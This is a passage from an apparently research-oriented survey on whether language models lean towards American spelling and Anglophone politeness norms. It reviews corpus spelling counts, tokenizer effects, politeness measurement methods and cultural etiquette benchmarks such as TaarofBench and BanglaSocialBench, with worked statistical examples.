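| Falcon RefinedWeb | Web pages | 77.3% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| RedPajama (sample) | Mixed | 76.0% | 66.1% | 72.4% |
| Dolma (sample) | Mixed | 77.3% | 67.8% | 75.1% |

The corpora differ much less than one might expect from their contents. All of them have around three American spellings for every British one, except BookCorpus, which is a collection of novels. BookCorpus matters here because novels contain a lot of dialogue, unlike most web pages.

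DiAlign works by cutting a text into every overlapping run of two to five words. A 50-word answer yields 190 of these. The program discards runs that contain names or consist only of common words like "of the", then looks up how frequent each remaining run is in American and in British books, using Google's counts for 1950 to 2022. For a run *g* with frequencies *f*ᵤₛ and *f*ᵤₖ, it calculates a direction and a weight:

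direction = log₂(*f*ᵤₛ ÷ *f*ᵤₖ)

weight = |*f*ᵤₛ − *f*ᵤₖ| ÷ (*f*ᵤₛ + *f*ᵤₖ)

The weight goes up by half if the run includes a word from the list of pairs. The program multiplies direction by weight, adds up the American and British evidence separately, and reports the American share of the combined total.

Suppose a text has only two useful runs. The first is four times as frequent in American books, so its direction is log₂ 4 = 2, its weight is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6, and it adds 1.2 to the American side. The second contains *colour* and is twice as frequent in British books. Its direction is 1 towards British, its weight is ⅓ × 1.5 = 0.5, and it adds 0.5 to the British side. The American share is 1.2 ÷ 1.7, or 71%, so DiAlign classifies the text as American.

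Nayeem and Rafiei tested the method on 750 short passages from HuffPost's US news and 750 from the BBC's coverage of England, and it assigned 93% to the right country. The outlets differ in style and subject matter, so the method may partly have been distinguishing the outlets rather than the countries.

Post-training data lean the same way. Nayeem and Rafiei counted nearly 29 million occurrences of the matched words in 21 public datasets, and 76.17% were American. The share was higher in the types of data that shape how an assistant talks to people, at 84.4% in chat examples and 80.9% across the datasets that record preferences and safety judgements, compared with 76.0% in the main group of instruction datasets. OpenOrca lowers the overall share because it supplies more than a third of all the occurrences and is 71.8% American.

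Employees of the software company Databricks wrote Dolly 15k, the least American dataset at 65.3%. WizardLM's dataset is the most American at 89.7%, and a language model wrote and rewrote its instructions. Models may therefore pass American forms on to later models through the examples they generate. The pattern isn't consistent, though, because volunteers wrote OpenAssistant's conversations, which are 83.1% American.

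### From training text to model output

A tokenizer breaks text into pieces before a model reads it. Frequent words tend to stay whole, while rarer ones break into several pieces. Nayeem and Rafiei tested nine tokenizers on their pairs and found that British forms generally needed more pieces. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, American spellings took 2.65 pieces on average and British ones 2.77, a gap of about 4.5%. The gap for vocabulary was 16%. Only the tokenizer of Velvet, a small Italian model, handled British spellings slightly better, and that difference was not statistically significant. British spellings are often a letter longer (*colour*, *travelled*, *catalogue*), so some of the gap might appear even with a tokenizer built on balanced text.

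Developers also reuse one another's tokenizers. StableLM 2 comes from a British company, but its tokenizer splits all the test words in the same places as GPT-4's. A model's country of origin therefore doesn't reliably show which variety of English its components favour.

The next test measured whether models give higher probability to British or American spellings. Nayeem and Rafiei put each spelling of a word into the same sentence, such as "The word is *colour*", and calculated each model's loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each token. A higher loss means that the model gives the sentence a lower probability. They kept only sentence pairs with equal numbers of tokens, to rule out the tokenizer as the explanation. All ten models they tested, five base models and the post-trained version of each, had a higher loss on the British sentences.

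| Model family | Extra cost of British spelling, base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.189 | 0.264 |
| StableLM | 0.210 | 0.400 |
| Ministral | 0.213 | 0.234 |
| Gemma | 0.226 | 0.340 |
| Falcon3 | 0.303 | 0.420 |

Over a seven-token sentence, the base Llama model's log-probability difference of 0.189 per token adds up to 7 × 0.189 = 1.32. Assuming natural logarithms, as is usual, this makes the American version about 3.8 times as likely as the British one, which is not far from the three-to-one balance of spellings in the corpora. After post-training, the American version becomes about 6.3 times as likely.

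The gap widened in all five families, which is consistent with the chat and preference data being more American. But Nayeem and Rafiei did not control what went into either stage, and they say that attributing the change to post-training would require controlled experiments. Their test sentences also mention a word more often than they use it, as in "The word is *colour*." Such sentences are unusual, and a model's reaction to them may differ from its habits in ordinary prose.

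Finally, they had ten models answer 600 questions in about 50 words each. Half were search queries with encyclopaedic answers, and half came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They removed questions containing any of the matched words, so that the wording would not influence the spelling in the answers. When the prompt asked for an answer in "English", DiAlign classed between 66% and 79% of each model's answers as American. When it asked for "British English", that share fell to between 30% and 51% for the seven larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the three smallest, it hardly changed and stayed above 63%.

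The larger models had therefore learned British forms well enough to produce them on request, though only in part. Their default output was about as American as the pretraining corpora. Some of this American slant may come from the questions, which could draw American subjects and phrases from anyone. Scoring human answers to the same questions would show how much.

### Is American English over-represented?

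Nayeem and Rafiei describe American English as overrepresented in the training data. Their statistical test compares the corpora with parity, or one British form for every American one. Parity would be a strange goal for a corpus, since the United States has about 340 million people and the United Kingdom about 69 million, making Americans 83% of the combined population. If that population is the target, a corpus with 75% American forms has a representation ratio of 75 ÷ 83, or 0.9, so American English is slightly underrepresented. The chat data, at 84%, match the target almost exactly. Only BookCorpus and a few kinds of post-training data slightly exceed it.

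The word fits better with a target that includes more countries. Schools and newspapers in India, Nigeria and many other former colonies use British-based spelling. India has around 270 million English speakers by one estimate, close to the American total. Adding just India and Nigeria to the comparison lowers the American share of speakers to about 39% and raises the ratio to 1.9. This wider target makes more sense for a product with users all over the world. Measured against it, American forms have about twice the share expected from the number of people who use each standard, assuming all speakers count equally regardless of how much they write.

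With the wider target, however, British spellings come from more than one community. If they make up a quarter of the spellings in a corpus, they could come from Leeds, Lagos, Delhi and Sydney in any proportion. Indian office letters that say "Kindly send the documents" and British ones that say "I wonder if you could possibly send the documents" would look the same in a count of *colour* and *centre*. A developer could balance the spellings by adding more British newspapers without making Nigerian conventions any more common.

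### What spelling and word counts miss

Word counts also contain errors. British programmers write *program*, and Oxford University Press prefers *organize*, so some "American" spellings come from British writers. In the other direction, Americans *lift* weights and carry a *torch* at the Olympics, and a simple count would treat both words as British. This could partly explain why vocabulary looks more evenly balanced than spelling. Nayeem and Rafiei removed the pair *mail* and *post* from one dataset because *post* there usually meant a post on a website. These errors are unlikely to reverse a three-to-one majority, but they make small differences between corpora hard to interpret.

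The larger problem is that spelling is weak evidence of a writer's conversational norms. A spell-checker set to US English will change a Ghanaian writer's *colour* to *color* but leave a deferential greeting alone. Someone who learned American spelling at school in Manila or Seoul may still refuse an invitation the way people do at home. Text with American spelling is more likely to be by an American, and an American is more likely to follow American conversational norms, but the evidence weakens with each inference.

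Much of the text in these corpora isn't conversation. Besides the patents in C4, Elazar and colleagues found that a single repository of scientific papers supplies more than 12% of RedPajama. RedPajama and Dolma do include forums, and one of the most frequent ten-word sequences in another corpus, OSCAR, is the standard text around a blog's comment box. But people in a comment section are usually strangers writing in public. They rarely ask a boss for leave or refuse a second helping from an aunt, and linguists have found that communities differ in situations like these.

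None of these audits counts polite or direct speech. Elazar and colleagues ran sixteen analyses on ten corpora, including analyses of duplicates, personal information, page location and toxic language. The toxicity analysis comes closest to measuring manner, but a text without insults can still be too blunt for its reader. Their search tool can count how often a phrase such as "could you please" occurs in a corpus, but it can't show how many requests omit the phrase or who was asking whom. To measure directness, someone has to identify the requests first and then judge how direct each one is.

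## How politeness and directness are measured in text

The linguists behind the request studies read every answer and coded it by hand. Yu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the potential of LLM-assisted annotation for corpus-based pragmatics and discourse analysis*, cite a project in which hand coding took about an hour per thousand words, even with a fairly simple scheme. Researchers who study language models usually have too much text to code by hand, so they use faster methods, each of which misses things a careful reader would notice.

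### Counting markers

The simplest method is to list words and phrases that signal politeness, count them and divide by the length of the text. Sakai and colleagues scored workplace emails this way. They took markers from earlier research, asked Claude to suggest more, and kept those that two of the researchers agreed on. Some markers signal indirectness and others soften an imposition, as apologies do. The score is the number of both kinds per 100 words:

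score = 100 × (indirectness markers + softening markers) ÷ words

An 80-word email with three apologies, two polite request forms and one hedge has six politeness markers, or 7.5 per 100 words. If the writer adds 80 words about who will cover the work, the rate halves to 3.75, although the email still contains the same six markers. By this measure, a model that writes long replies can therefore look blunter than a person who writes short ones.

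A plain count also ignores how a word is used. Intensifiers such as *truly* were among the markers that separated the Japanese emails from the American ones. But in one of the study's AI drafts, addressed to a supervisor, missing a friend's wedding is "truly not an option for me", and *truly* makes the demand firmer. Yu and colleagues point out that people can apologise with *oops*, and that *sorry* may only express sympathy, as it often does in Nigeria. A human coder can tell these cases apart, and a language model can to some extent. When Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 label the parts of English apologies, its accuracy came close to a human coder's.

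### Training a classifier on people's ratings

A classifier learns from rated examples which features go with politeness, so nobody has to decide in advance what each word is worth. Much of the later work builds on the Stanford Politeness Corpus, which Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013), in *A Computational Approach to Politeness with Application to Social Factors*, assembled from nearly 11,000 requests by Wikipedia editors and users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Five people living in the United States rated each request on a slider from very impolite to very polite, imagining that a co-worker had emailed it. Some raters are harsher than others, so the researchers rescaled each person's ratings before averaging them:

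*z* = (rating − that rater's mean) ÷ that rater's standard deviation

On this scale, requests with "please" in the middle of a sentence ("Could you please say more") averaged 0.49, well on the polite side, while requests that began with "please" ("Please do not remove warnings") averaged −0.30. A count of politeness markers would treat the two alike. But the classifier learns its raters' norms from their ratings, so it might give a lower score to the Indian English "Kindly send the documents".

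The best classifier correctly labeled 84% of Wikipedia requests as polite or impolite, compared with 87% for a new group of human raters. When trained on Wikipedia and tested on Stack Exchange, it was correct 68% of the time, compared with 81% for people. These figures cover only the most polite and least polite quarters of the data. In the middle half, all five raters agreed on whether a Wikipedia request was polite or impolite less than 10% of the time. Choosing between two courteous ways to turn down a boss is more like judging requests in that middle half than judging the extremes.

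In *TyDiP*, Srinivasan and Choi (2022) collected ratings for 500 Wikipedia requests in each of nine languages, including Hindi, Korean, Tamil and Russian. They then tested a multilingual model trained to classify politeness using only the American ratings of English. Its accuracy averaged 81% across the nine languages, ranging from 67% in Russian to 87% in Hindi. This suggests that politeness has a good deal in common across languages, but the way they screened raters may have inflated the result. They rejected applicants whose scores were far from the predictions of a classifier trained on the same American ratings. The screening used only requests that the classifier labeled with high confidence, and speakers of four of the languages checked some of its predictions. Still, people whose norms differed most from American ones were the least likely to pass.

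Rescaling each rater's scores sets every rater's average to zero, so every language's average comes out near zero too. This is harmless within one language, but it hides whether, say, Korean editors are more polite on average than Spanish ones.

### Comparing four languages with one lexicon

Havaldar and colleagues took 5,700 short passages from Wikipedia discussion pages in each of English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. Three native speakers rated each passage on a five-point scale from rude to polite, and the researchers did not adjust the ratings. The average rating was closer to "slightly polite" for Japanese and closest to neutral for the other languages. Japanese editors may write more politely, or Japanese raters may be more generous, but we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

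To find out which expressions mattered, the researchers needed word categories that matched across languages. They started from PoliteLex, a set of English and Mandarin word lists from *Studying Politeness across Cultures Using English Twitter and Mandarin Weibo* (2020), and extended it in four steps:

1. They machine-translated the English lists into Spanish and the Chinese lists into Japanese.
2. They added words with similar meanings, so that the Spanish list for "sorry" gained *perdón* as well as *lo siento*.
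3. They removed words that did not go up and down in politeness with the rest of their category. The Spanish *señala* ("points out") left the list of hedges this way.
4. They trained a model to predict the ratings, calculated how much each word pushed a prediction towards polite or rude, and averaged the results by category.

With plain machine translation, 57% of the Japanese passages contained a listed word. Steps 2 and 3 raised this to 90%.

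Thanks and apologies signalled politeness in all four languages. "Please" was a strong sign of politeness in Japanese but not in the other three, where editors write things like "This has been debated to death; please read the archives." Words such as "bro" and "mate" signalled rudeness in English and Chinese but politeness in Japanese. Yes-or-no questions tended to be polite only in English and were rudest in Chinese. Because the same marker can signal politeness in one language and rudeness in another, a single list of "polite words" would give wrong results for at least one of them.

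The result for questions is less reliable than the others because the researchers translated all the passages into English and used an English classifier to find the questions. The setting also matters. The earlier study found that words for group membership were associated with politeness on Weibo, a Chinese social network, but Chinese speakers may well use such words warmly there and sarcastically in an argument over an encyclopaedia article.

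### Asking members of the community

Since classifiers depend on human ratings, researchers can also ask people to rate a model's replies directly. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), people read emails as if a colleague had sent them and rated their politeness from 1 to 5. Each email had 6.7 raters on average. The project recruited its 506 raters to be broadly representative of the US population, according to *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025). A high score therefore means that Americans found the email polite.

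Raters also disagree with one another. Researchers usually report agreement after subtracting what chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each call 90% of replies polite, they will agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. If they agree on 85%, κ is (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or only 0.17. Havaldar and colleagues report a κ of 0.186. This is low partly because this version of κ treats "polite" and "slightly polite" as a complete disagreement, and partly because people within a community differ. Averaging over many raters reduces the effect of these disagreements, but one native speaker's verdict is weak evidence about a community.

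Ratings also depend on whether the question is about politeness or proper behavior. An Iranian might agree that a student who takes the better chair and thanks the professor is polite, but not that the student behaved properly. Gohari Sadr and colleagues found that a politeness classifier also rated replies as polite when they broke the Iranian etiquette of taarof. A study of conversational norms should therefore ask whether a reply is appropriate from this speaker to this listener, and ask about directness separately.

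### Language models as judges

Researchers who use an LLM judge give it the situation, the reply and a description of the scale, and ask for a score. A judge costs little to run and can use context that a word count ignores. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) reports a test in which a judge had to name the politeness strategy behind each remark. The judge matched the researchers' own labels on 91% of 43 items. On 135 feedback items from Zhao and Hawkins, it matched 70% of the labels. It identified all 31 blunt remarks but only 1 of the 14 hints.

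The people who labelled those hints knew what the speaker privately thought, so they could recognise "It was interesting" as criticism of a performance the speaker had rated zero out of three. The judge had only the words, and a human reader given the same words might also have missed the criticism. Any method that uses only the text has this weakness, which matters most for high-context communication.

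LLM judges may also avoid the ends of a scale. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia, rated models' writing quality, with average scores from 1.16 to 3.82. LLM judges' averages ranged only from 1.89 to 2.89, and they ranked two of the models in the opposite order on one criterion. The study did not cover politeness, but a judge that used a similarly narrow range for politeness would make a serious mismatch look minor.

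More seriously, the judge may share the tested model's skew. If both have learned that it is gracious to accept an offer at once, the judge will give a high score to a reply that an Iranian would mark down. A second judge trained on similar text may not help, since both judges could have the same skew. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of multilingual research, found that 15 of 33 papers relied on a single family of judge models and that 8 did not check the judge against human judgments or reference labels. Some of the others checked only in English. The survey also cites evidence that judges agree less with people on culturally specific replies. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges also agree poorly with one another on cultural sensitivity.

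### Checking honorifics by rule

Honorifics are easier to check because they are visible in the form of the words. *LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested models as in-car assistants for Korean drivers, using three Korean speech levels that differ mainly in how sentences end: *hapsyo* (formal and polite), *haeyo* (polite but everyday) and *hae* (casual, for friends and family). A program checks the ending of each sentence in a reply and fails the reply if any ending belongs to the wrong level. Replies that pass go to three LLM judges, which decide by majority vote.

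Across eight candidate judges, agreement with human annotators averaged 69% without the rule and 94% with it. For *hapsyo* alone, agreement rose from 56% to 97%, because the judges had been confusing it with *haeyo*. The eleven models under test had similar trouble. When told which level to use, they complied 87% of the time for *hae*, 66% for *hapsyo* and 55% for *haeyo*, although *haeyo* is the level Koreans use most in speech.

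These figures measure how well a model follows an instruction about form, not which level it would use with an elderly stranger without being told. A refusal can also have correct endings and still be too blunt. The rules work only for Korean.

Translating text before scoring it can remove these forms. The three Japanese ways of telling someone that today is Saturday all become the same English sentence. Sakai and colleagues translated their Japanese emails into English so that one marker list would fit both groups, though their bilingual coder also consulted the originals. Srinivasan and Choi found that GPT-3's accuracy in classifying Korean requests fell from 71% to 62% when they first put the requests through Google Translate. Their multilingual model lost only three points on Korean (eight requests out of 250) and did slightly better on Hindi after translation. The effect therefore varies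 with the language and the classifier, so a study that translates needs to check it each time.

### A definition of skew

None of these scores shows by itself that a model favours English speakers. For that, a study has to compare the model with at least two groups of people in the same situation, such as turning down a boss's invitation. It places every reply on a directness scale and works out what share of replies falls at each point, for the model (*M*), for a community (*C*) and for an Anglophone reference group (*A*). The skew against that community is then:

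skew = distance(*M*, *C*) − distance(*M*, *A*)

A positive value means that the model is closer to the Anglophone group. A suitable distance is the average number of points replies would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. This equals the sum of the gaps, at each point on the scale, between the two distributions' running totals of shares, counted from the left.

The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the calculation.

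| | 1 (hint) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (very direct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anglophone group | 0% | 10% | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| Community C | 20% | 40% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Model X | 0% | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Model Y | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Model X's running totals are 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100, and the Anglophone group's are 0, 10, 40, 80 and 100. The gaps add up to 20 percentage points, a distance of 0.2. Community C's totals are 20, 60, 90, 100 and 100, which puts it 1.2 from Model X. The skew is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0, so Model X is one point closer to the Anglophone group than to Community C.

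Model Y always gives the same middling answer, which is 0.9 from both the Anglophone group and Community C, so its skew is zero. It still suits neither group well. People in Community C could fairly complain, but they couldn't attribute the problem to Anglophone manners. Showing that a model gets a community's norms wrong therefore doesn't show that it is skewed.

Researchers should do the calculation separately for each situation. By Iranian standards, a model with American habits would be too indirect in its requests and too direct in accepting offers, and these errors could cancel out in an average. It also helps to choose situations in which the two groups differ, because the skew can never exceed the distance between them (1.4 in the table). Finally, further comparison groups are needed because a model that is close to Americans may be just as close to Germans, in which case "Anglophone"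 is the wrong name for its manner.

Comparing ratings across communities assumes that a score of 3 means the same to everyone. Coders can instead apply fixed categories, such as the nine types of request, but these lead them to misread some conventions. Members of each community can also rate a mix of the model's replies and their own community's replies without knowing which is which. The measured distance between the two sets of replies then depends on only one community's understanding of the scale, although distances for different communities may no longer be in quite the same units.

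### Why a few people per country are not enough

Small samples make the result noisy and can also bias it. Suppose the Anglophone group and the model both behaved exactly like Community C in the table, so the true distances and the skew were all zero. Five people from Community C would rarely match its percentages exactly, and because a distance can't be negative, sampling error can only raise the measured distance. That distance would average about 0.4 with five people and about 0.1 with a hundred. A study of a hundred Americans and five people from Community C would therefore tend to find a skew of about 0.3 where there was none.

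Sakai and colleagues calculated that their study of only two countries needed 86 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Larger samples don't help if they come from an unusual part of the community. Srinivasan and Choi required their raters to translate into English, so their Hindi and Tamil ratings come only from people who know English and who may have picked up some English-speaking norms along with the language.

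## Scenario tests scored against native speakers' judgements

In a scenario test, researchers describe a social situation to a model, have it write or choose a reply, and compare the reply with what members of a community consider appropriate. How much they can learn from the test depends on who set the standard and how they score replies against it.

### Persian ritual politeness

Gohari Sadr and colleagues drew on 15 sources, including linguistic studies and a cultural guide hosted by the Australian broadcaster SBS, to identify 30 types of taarof ritual, such as declining an offer before accepting it or playing down a compliment. They wrote 150 scenes and noted what an Iranian would expect the other person to do in each. GPT-4 produced two variations of every scene, with new places or roles but the same expected behaviour, which brought the total to 450. Five native Persian speakers then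 reviewed the whole set, which the researchers named TaarofBench.

About 70% of the scenes call for taarof. For example, when a boss gets up for coffee and offers an employee a cup, the employee should decline at first. In the other 30%, taarof would be out of place. In one of these, an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting and offers some to the CEO, who could seem disrespectful by declining. The model reads the scene in English, is told that it takes place in Iran, and writes the next line. GPT-4 then answers yes or no to whether that line matches the expected behaviour, which doesn't require knowing Iranian etiquette. It agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 50 replies.

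The five models, all from 2024, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with extra training on Persian text. The researchers also gave 30 of the scenes to 11 native Persian speakers, 11 heritage speakers (people with a family connection to the language who usually grew up elsewhere) and 11 non-Iranians. The table shows how often each group's replies met the expectation.

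| | Scenes that call for taarof | Scenes that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| The five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

Native speakers failed almost one time in five when taarof was called for, so a realistic target for a model is about 82%. The models scored 40 to 48 points below that. Their high scores in the right-hand column don't show that they know when to drop the ritual, because a model that took every offer at face value would also do well on scenes like the tea, though badly on scenes like the coffee.

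The best models scored about the same as the non-Iranians. But two groups can both score 42% while failing different scenes, and "non-Iranian" doesn't mean "Anglophone", so the similar scores don't show that the models behave like Westerners. TaarofBench is strong evidence that these models fitted Iranian norms poorly, but it can't show a skew towards English-speaking norms without an English-speaking comparison group.

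The models did worst with compliments and requests. When a dinner host told guests to feel free to ask for anything else they'd like, Llama 3 replied that it had been hoping to taste the kebabs, but an Iranian guest should hesitate to ask for something that might cause trouble. The standard for requests is less certain than the others because Eslamirasekh found that Persian speakers usually make requests directly. Both findings could be right if people ask friends for small things directly but hold back as guests. Native speakers' scores on the request scenes alone would help to settle this.

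Intel's Polite Guard, the openly available classifier that missed many of these failures, rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% of the replies met Iranian expectations. At least 42.8% of the replies were therefore rated polite or somewhat polite but did not meet those expectations. In a typical example, a co-worker offers to share lunch, and the employee thanks them warmly and says yes.

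Yes-or-no scoring can also mark a response correct when its reasoning is wrong. GPT-4o turned down a female colleague's offer of lunch because it considered sharing food inappropriate "given our genders", but taarof calls for the same first refusal whoever is offering. Both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku met the expectation more often when the other person was a woman (44% against 31% for GPT-4o), so some of their correct answers may come from gender stereotypes rather than an understanding of the ritual.

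### What changes when the prompt is in Persian

When the researchers translated the same scenes into Persian, DeepSeek V3's score on the scenes that call for taarof rose from 36.6% to 68.6%. GPT-4o's score rose by 33 points, Claude 3.5 Haiku's by 25, Llama 3's by 13 and Dorna's by 11.

Nobody had retrained the models, so they must already have had much of the knowledge. They didn't use it when prompted in English, even though the prompts said that the scene took place in Iran. Deleting the mention of Iran made little difference to the three larger models, which suggests that they had hardly used that detail. The English version must have contained enough information, since the native speakers scored 81.8% on it. Twelve worked examples in the prompt also raised Llama 3's score by about 20 points without any retraining.

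Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the effect. A Persian translation can contain the set phrases of taarof, which make the ritual easier to recognise than an English paraphrase does. The researchers also report no separate check of how well GPT-4 judged replies in Persian. Still, these features probably don't account for gains of more than 30 points.

This result makes it hard to argue that the larger models saw too little Persian to learn the norm, which would be the simplest explanation. It also means that an Iranian who writes to a model in English, as many do at work or abroad, is likely to get replies with less suitable manners than one who writes in Persian. Training on extra Persian text did not close the gap in English. Dorna, a Llama 3 model with such training, scored 40.7%, slightly below the original model.

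Newer models show a similar gap between identifying a user's country and using its units of measurement. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tested models including Google's Gemma 4, from 2026. It gave them conversations containing clues to the user's country, such as a French shop's website, and then asked about the temperature, distance or price in a picture. With two clues, the models could name the country almost perfectly when asked, but they often answered in the wrong units. For the larger models, most of the gap disappeared when the prompt told them to work out the user's background before answering.

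When given no clues about the user's country, the models that guessed one mostly guessed the United States, but they mostly answered in metric units. A model can therefore assume a user is American without following American conventions. Units are also much simpler than manners, because a country has one official system and using the wrong unit doesn't cause offence.

Models don't always respond differently when the language changes. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) compares how people and models interpret words for "this" and "that". In one condition, English speakers preferred one reading by 81.5% to 18.5%, while Chinese speakers split 52% to 44.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, gave nearly the same answers in both languages, with a difference of at most six points in any of the four conditions. In both languages, the models' answers were closer to the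 English speakers'. The comparison is better evidence of skew than TaarofBench because it includes an English-speaking group, but it concerns how people interpret words, not how they treat one another.

### Five reply styles in eight countries

In *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (2025), Havaldar, Rai and colleagues covered more countries with fewer scenes. They combined six situations, such as giving criticism or offering food, with eight relationships, such as boss and employee or husband and wife, to get 48 conversations. For each, OpenAI's o3 model wrote an opening line and five replies that say the same thing in different styles. When a friend asks about a failed exam, for instance, the replies range from proud ("I'm sure I'll pass every future exam") to humble. Three people from each country chose the reply they found most appropriate. A model was then told which country's norms to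 follow and chose from the same five replies, all in English.

Claude 3.5 Haiku is from 2024 and the other four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5) are from 2025. The averages for China and Korea below are recalculated from the individual scores and differ slightly from the published ones.

| Country | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| America | 64.2% | 56.3–70.8% |
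| Netherlands | 63.8% | 56.3–72.9% |
| Nigeria | 58.8% | 54.2–60.4% |
| China | 55.8% | 47.9–64.6% |
| Mexico | 55.8% | 45.8–66.7% |
| Japan | 52.1% | 45.8–60.4% |
| Korea | 52.1% | 47.9–56.3% |
| India | 49.2% | 43.8–54.2% |

Havaldar and colleagues conclude that models adapt best to Western norms. The problem with this conclusion is how they decided which answers were correct. They reasoned, sensibly, that no single style is right for a whole country, so they accepted a range. They numbered the replies from 1 to 5, took the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the three raters' choices, and set the range at

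μ ± 0.674σ

This range would contain the middle half of people's choices if those choices followed a bell curve. They then rounded its ends to whole numbers. In their example, a range of 1.25 to 2.67 makes replies 1, 2 and 3 correct. A model choosing at random would score 60% on that conversation, higher than the average accuracy for six of the eight countries.

Not every conversation has a range that wide. The next table works through some choices that three raters could make.

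| Raters' choices | Range | Correct replies | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 to 2.00 | 2 | 20% |
| 2, 2, 3 | 2.02 to 2.65 | 2, 3 | 40% |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.45 to 2.55 | 1, 2, 3 | 60% |
| 1, 1, 4 | 1.05 to 2.95 | 1, 2, 3 | 60% |
| 1, 5, 5 | 2.40 to 4.94 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 80% |

Conversations are easier to get right when the raters disagree more. The rule also gives odd results, as in the fourth row, where reply 4 counts as wrong although one rater chose it, and replies 2 and 3 count as correct although nobody chose them. Because the range surrounds the average, it tends to include the middle of the scale, so a model that always chose the neutral reply, regardless of country, might score better than random guessing.

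This matters for the claim about Western norms because raters in one country may disagree more than raters in another. Suppose that the American raters typically split like the third row and the Indian raters like the second. Guessing would then score 60% for America and 40% for India, a wider gap than the 15 points between the models' actual averages. The formula that corrects rater agreement for chance can also correct these scores for guessing:

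America: (64.2 − 60) ÷ (100 − 60) = 0.10

India: (49.2 − 40) ÷ (100 − 40) = 0.15

On these invented splits, the models would do better on Indian norms. If instead the American raters agreed more than the Indian ones, the models' advantage on American norms would be even larger than it looks. Havaldar and colleagues do not give a guessing score for each country, so the ranking is not evidence for or against the idea that models suit Western users best.

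The samples are also small. Fifteen points is about seven of 48 conversations, and a single model's score for one country has a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way. With three raters per country, one unusual rater can shift the accepted range for every conversation. The ranking of countries also varies by model. GPT-5 mini did better on Dutch and Mexican norms than on American ones, and Claude 3.5 Haiku did equally well on American and Nigerian ones.

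Even a flawless version of this test would measure only whether a model can pick out a Korean style on request, not which style it uses when a Korean user asks for help.

### Bangla pronouns

Sijan, Rifat and colleagues (2026), in *BanglaSocialBench*, also allowed for more than one right answer, but they reported what guessing would score. Bangla has three words for "you": *apni* for elders, strangers and people in authority, *tumi* for peers and for polite speech to someone junior, and *tui* for close friends, siblings and children. In 590 scenes, such as a mother angrily asking her teenage son about his studies, the model has to choose one. Native speakers wrote the scenes, and two of them labelled each one independently. They accepted two pronouns in 157 scenes and one in the other 433, so guessing scores

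(433 × ⅓ + 157 × ⅔) ÷ 590 = 42.2%

The 12 models, all from 2024 and 2025, scored from 46% (the small Llama 3 model) to 81% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) on forms of address overall, a category that also includes 392 four-option questions about kinship terms and titles. Guessing would score about 35% on the whole category.

Most models erred by being too formal far more often than by being too familiar. DeepSeek V3.1 and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 often chose *apni* where a Bangladeshi would say *tumi* or *tui*. Errors clustered in informal settings and in scenes where an older person speaks to a younger one. An uncle who addresses his small niece as *apni* would sound cold, or as if he were joking.

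If the models had simply carried American informality into Bangla, one would expect the opposite error, too much informality. English has only one "you", so it gives a model little guidance on which Bangla form to use. Sijan and colleagues suggest that the Bangla text in training data is mostly formal or translated. If so, the skew is within the Bangla text itself, and a developer could make it worse by adding more newspapers. Alternatively, post-training may teach models to be cautious. The study did not test either explanation.

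The models also seem not to capture variation in usage. In scenes where native speakers accepted two pronouns, five of the six models with accessible probabilities typically assigned almost all of their probability to one.

In another part of the test, models choose from four possible responses to everyday situations, including refusals, compliments and hospitality. In Bangladesh, as in Iran, a host should keep offering when a guest politely declines food. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, chose the expected response 87% of the time. This looks much better than the results for taarof, but choosing a good reply from four is easier than writing one, and these prompts were in the local language.

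### Japanese honorifics and refusals

Braun (2026), in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, introduced J-PragEval, a Japanese test with 56 items on each of four topics: honorifics, dropped subjects, verbs that distinguish one's own group from outsiders, and indirect refusals. Each item has two scenarios, meant to differ only in the social situation, and two possible continuations. Braun calculated which continuation the model gave a higher probability per token and checked whether this switched with the scenario. Braun tested only TinySwallow, a small Japanese model with 1.5 billion parameters, from January 2025.

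For honorifics, the preference switched in 93% of items, so the model clearly responds to who is speaking to whom, but it can switch to the wrong form. It favoured the correct continuation in only 55% of items under one scenario and 34% under the other, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

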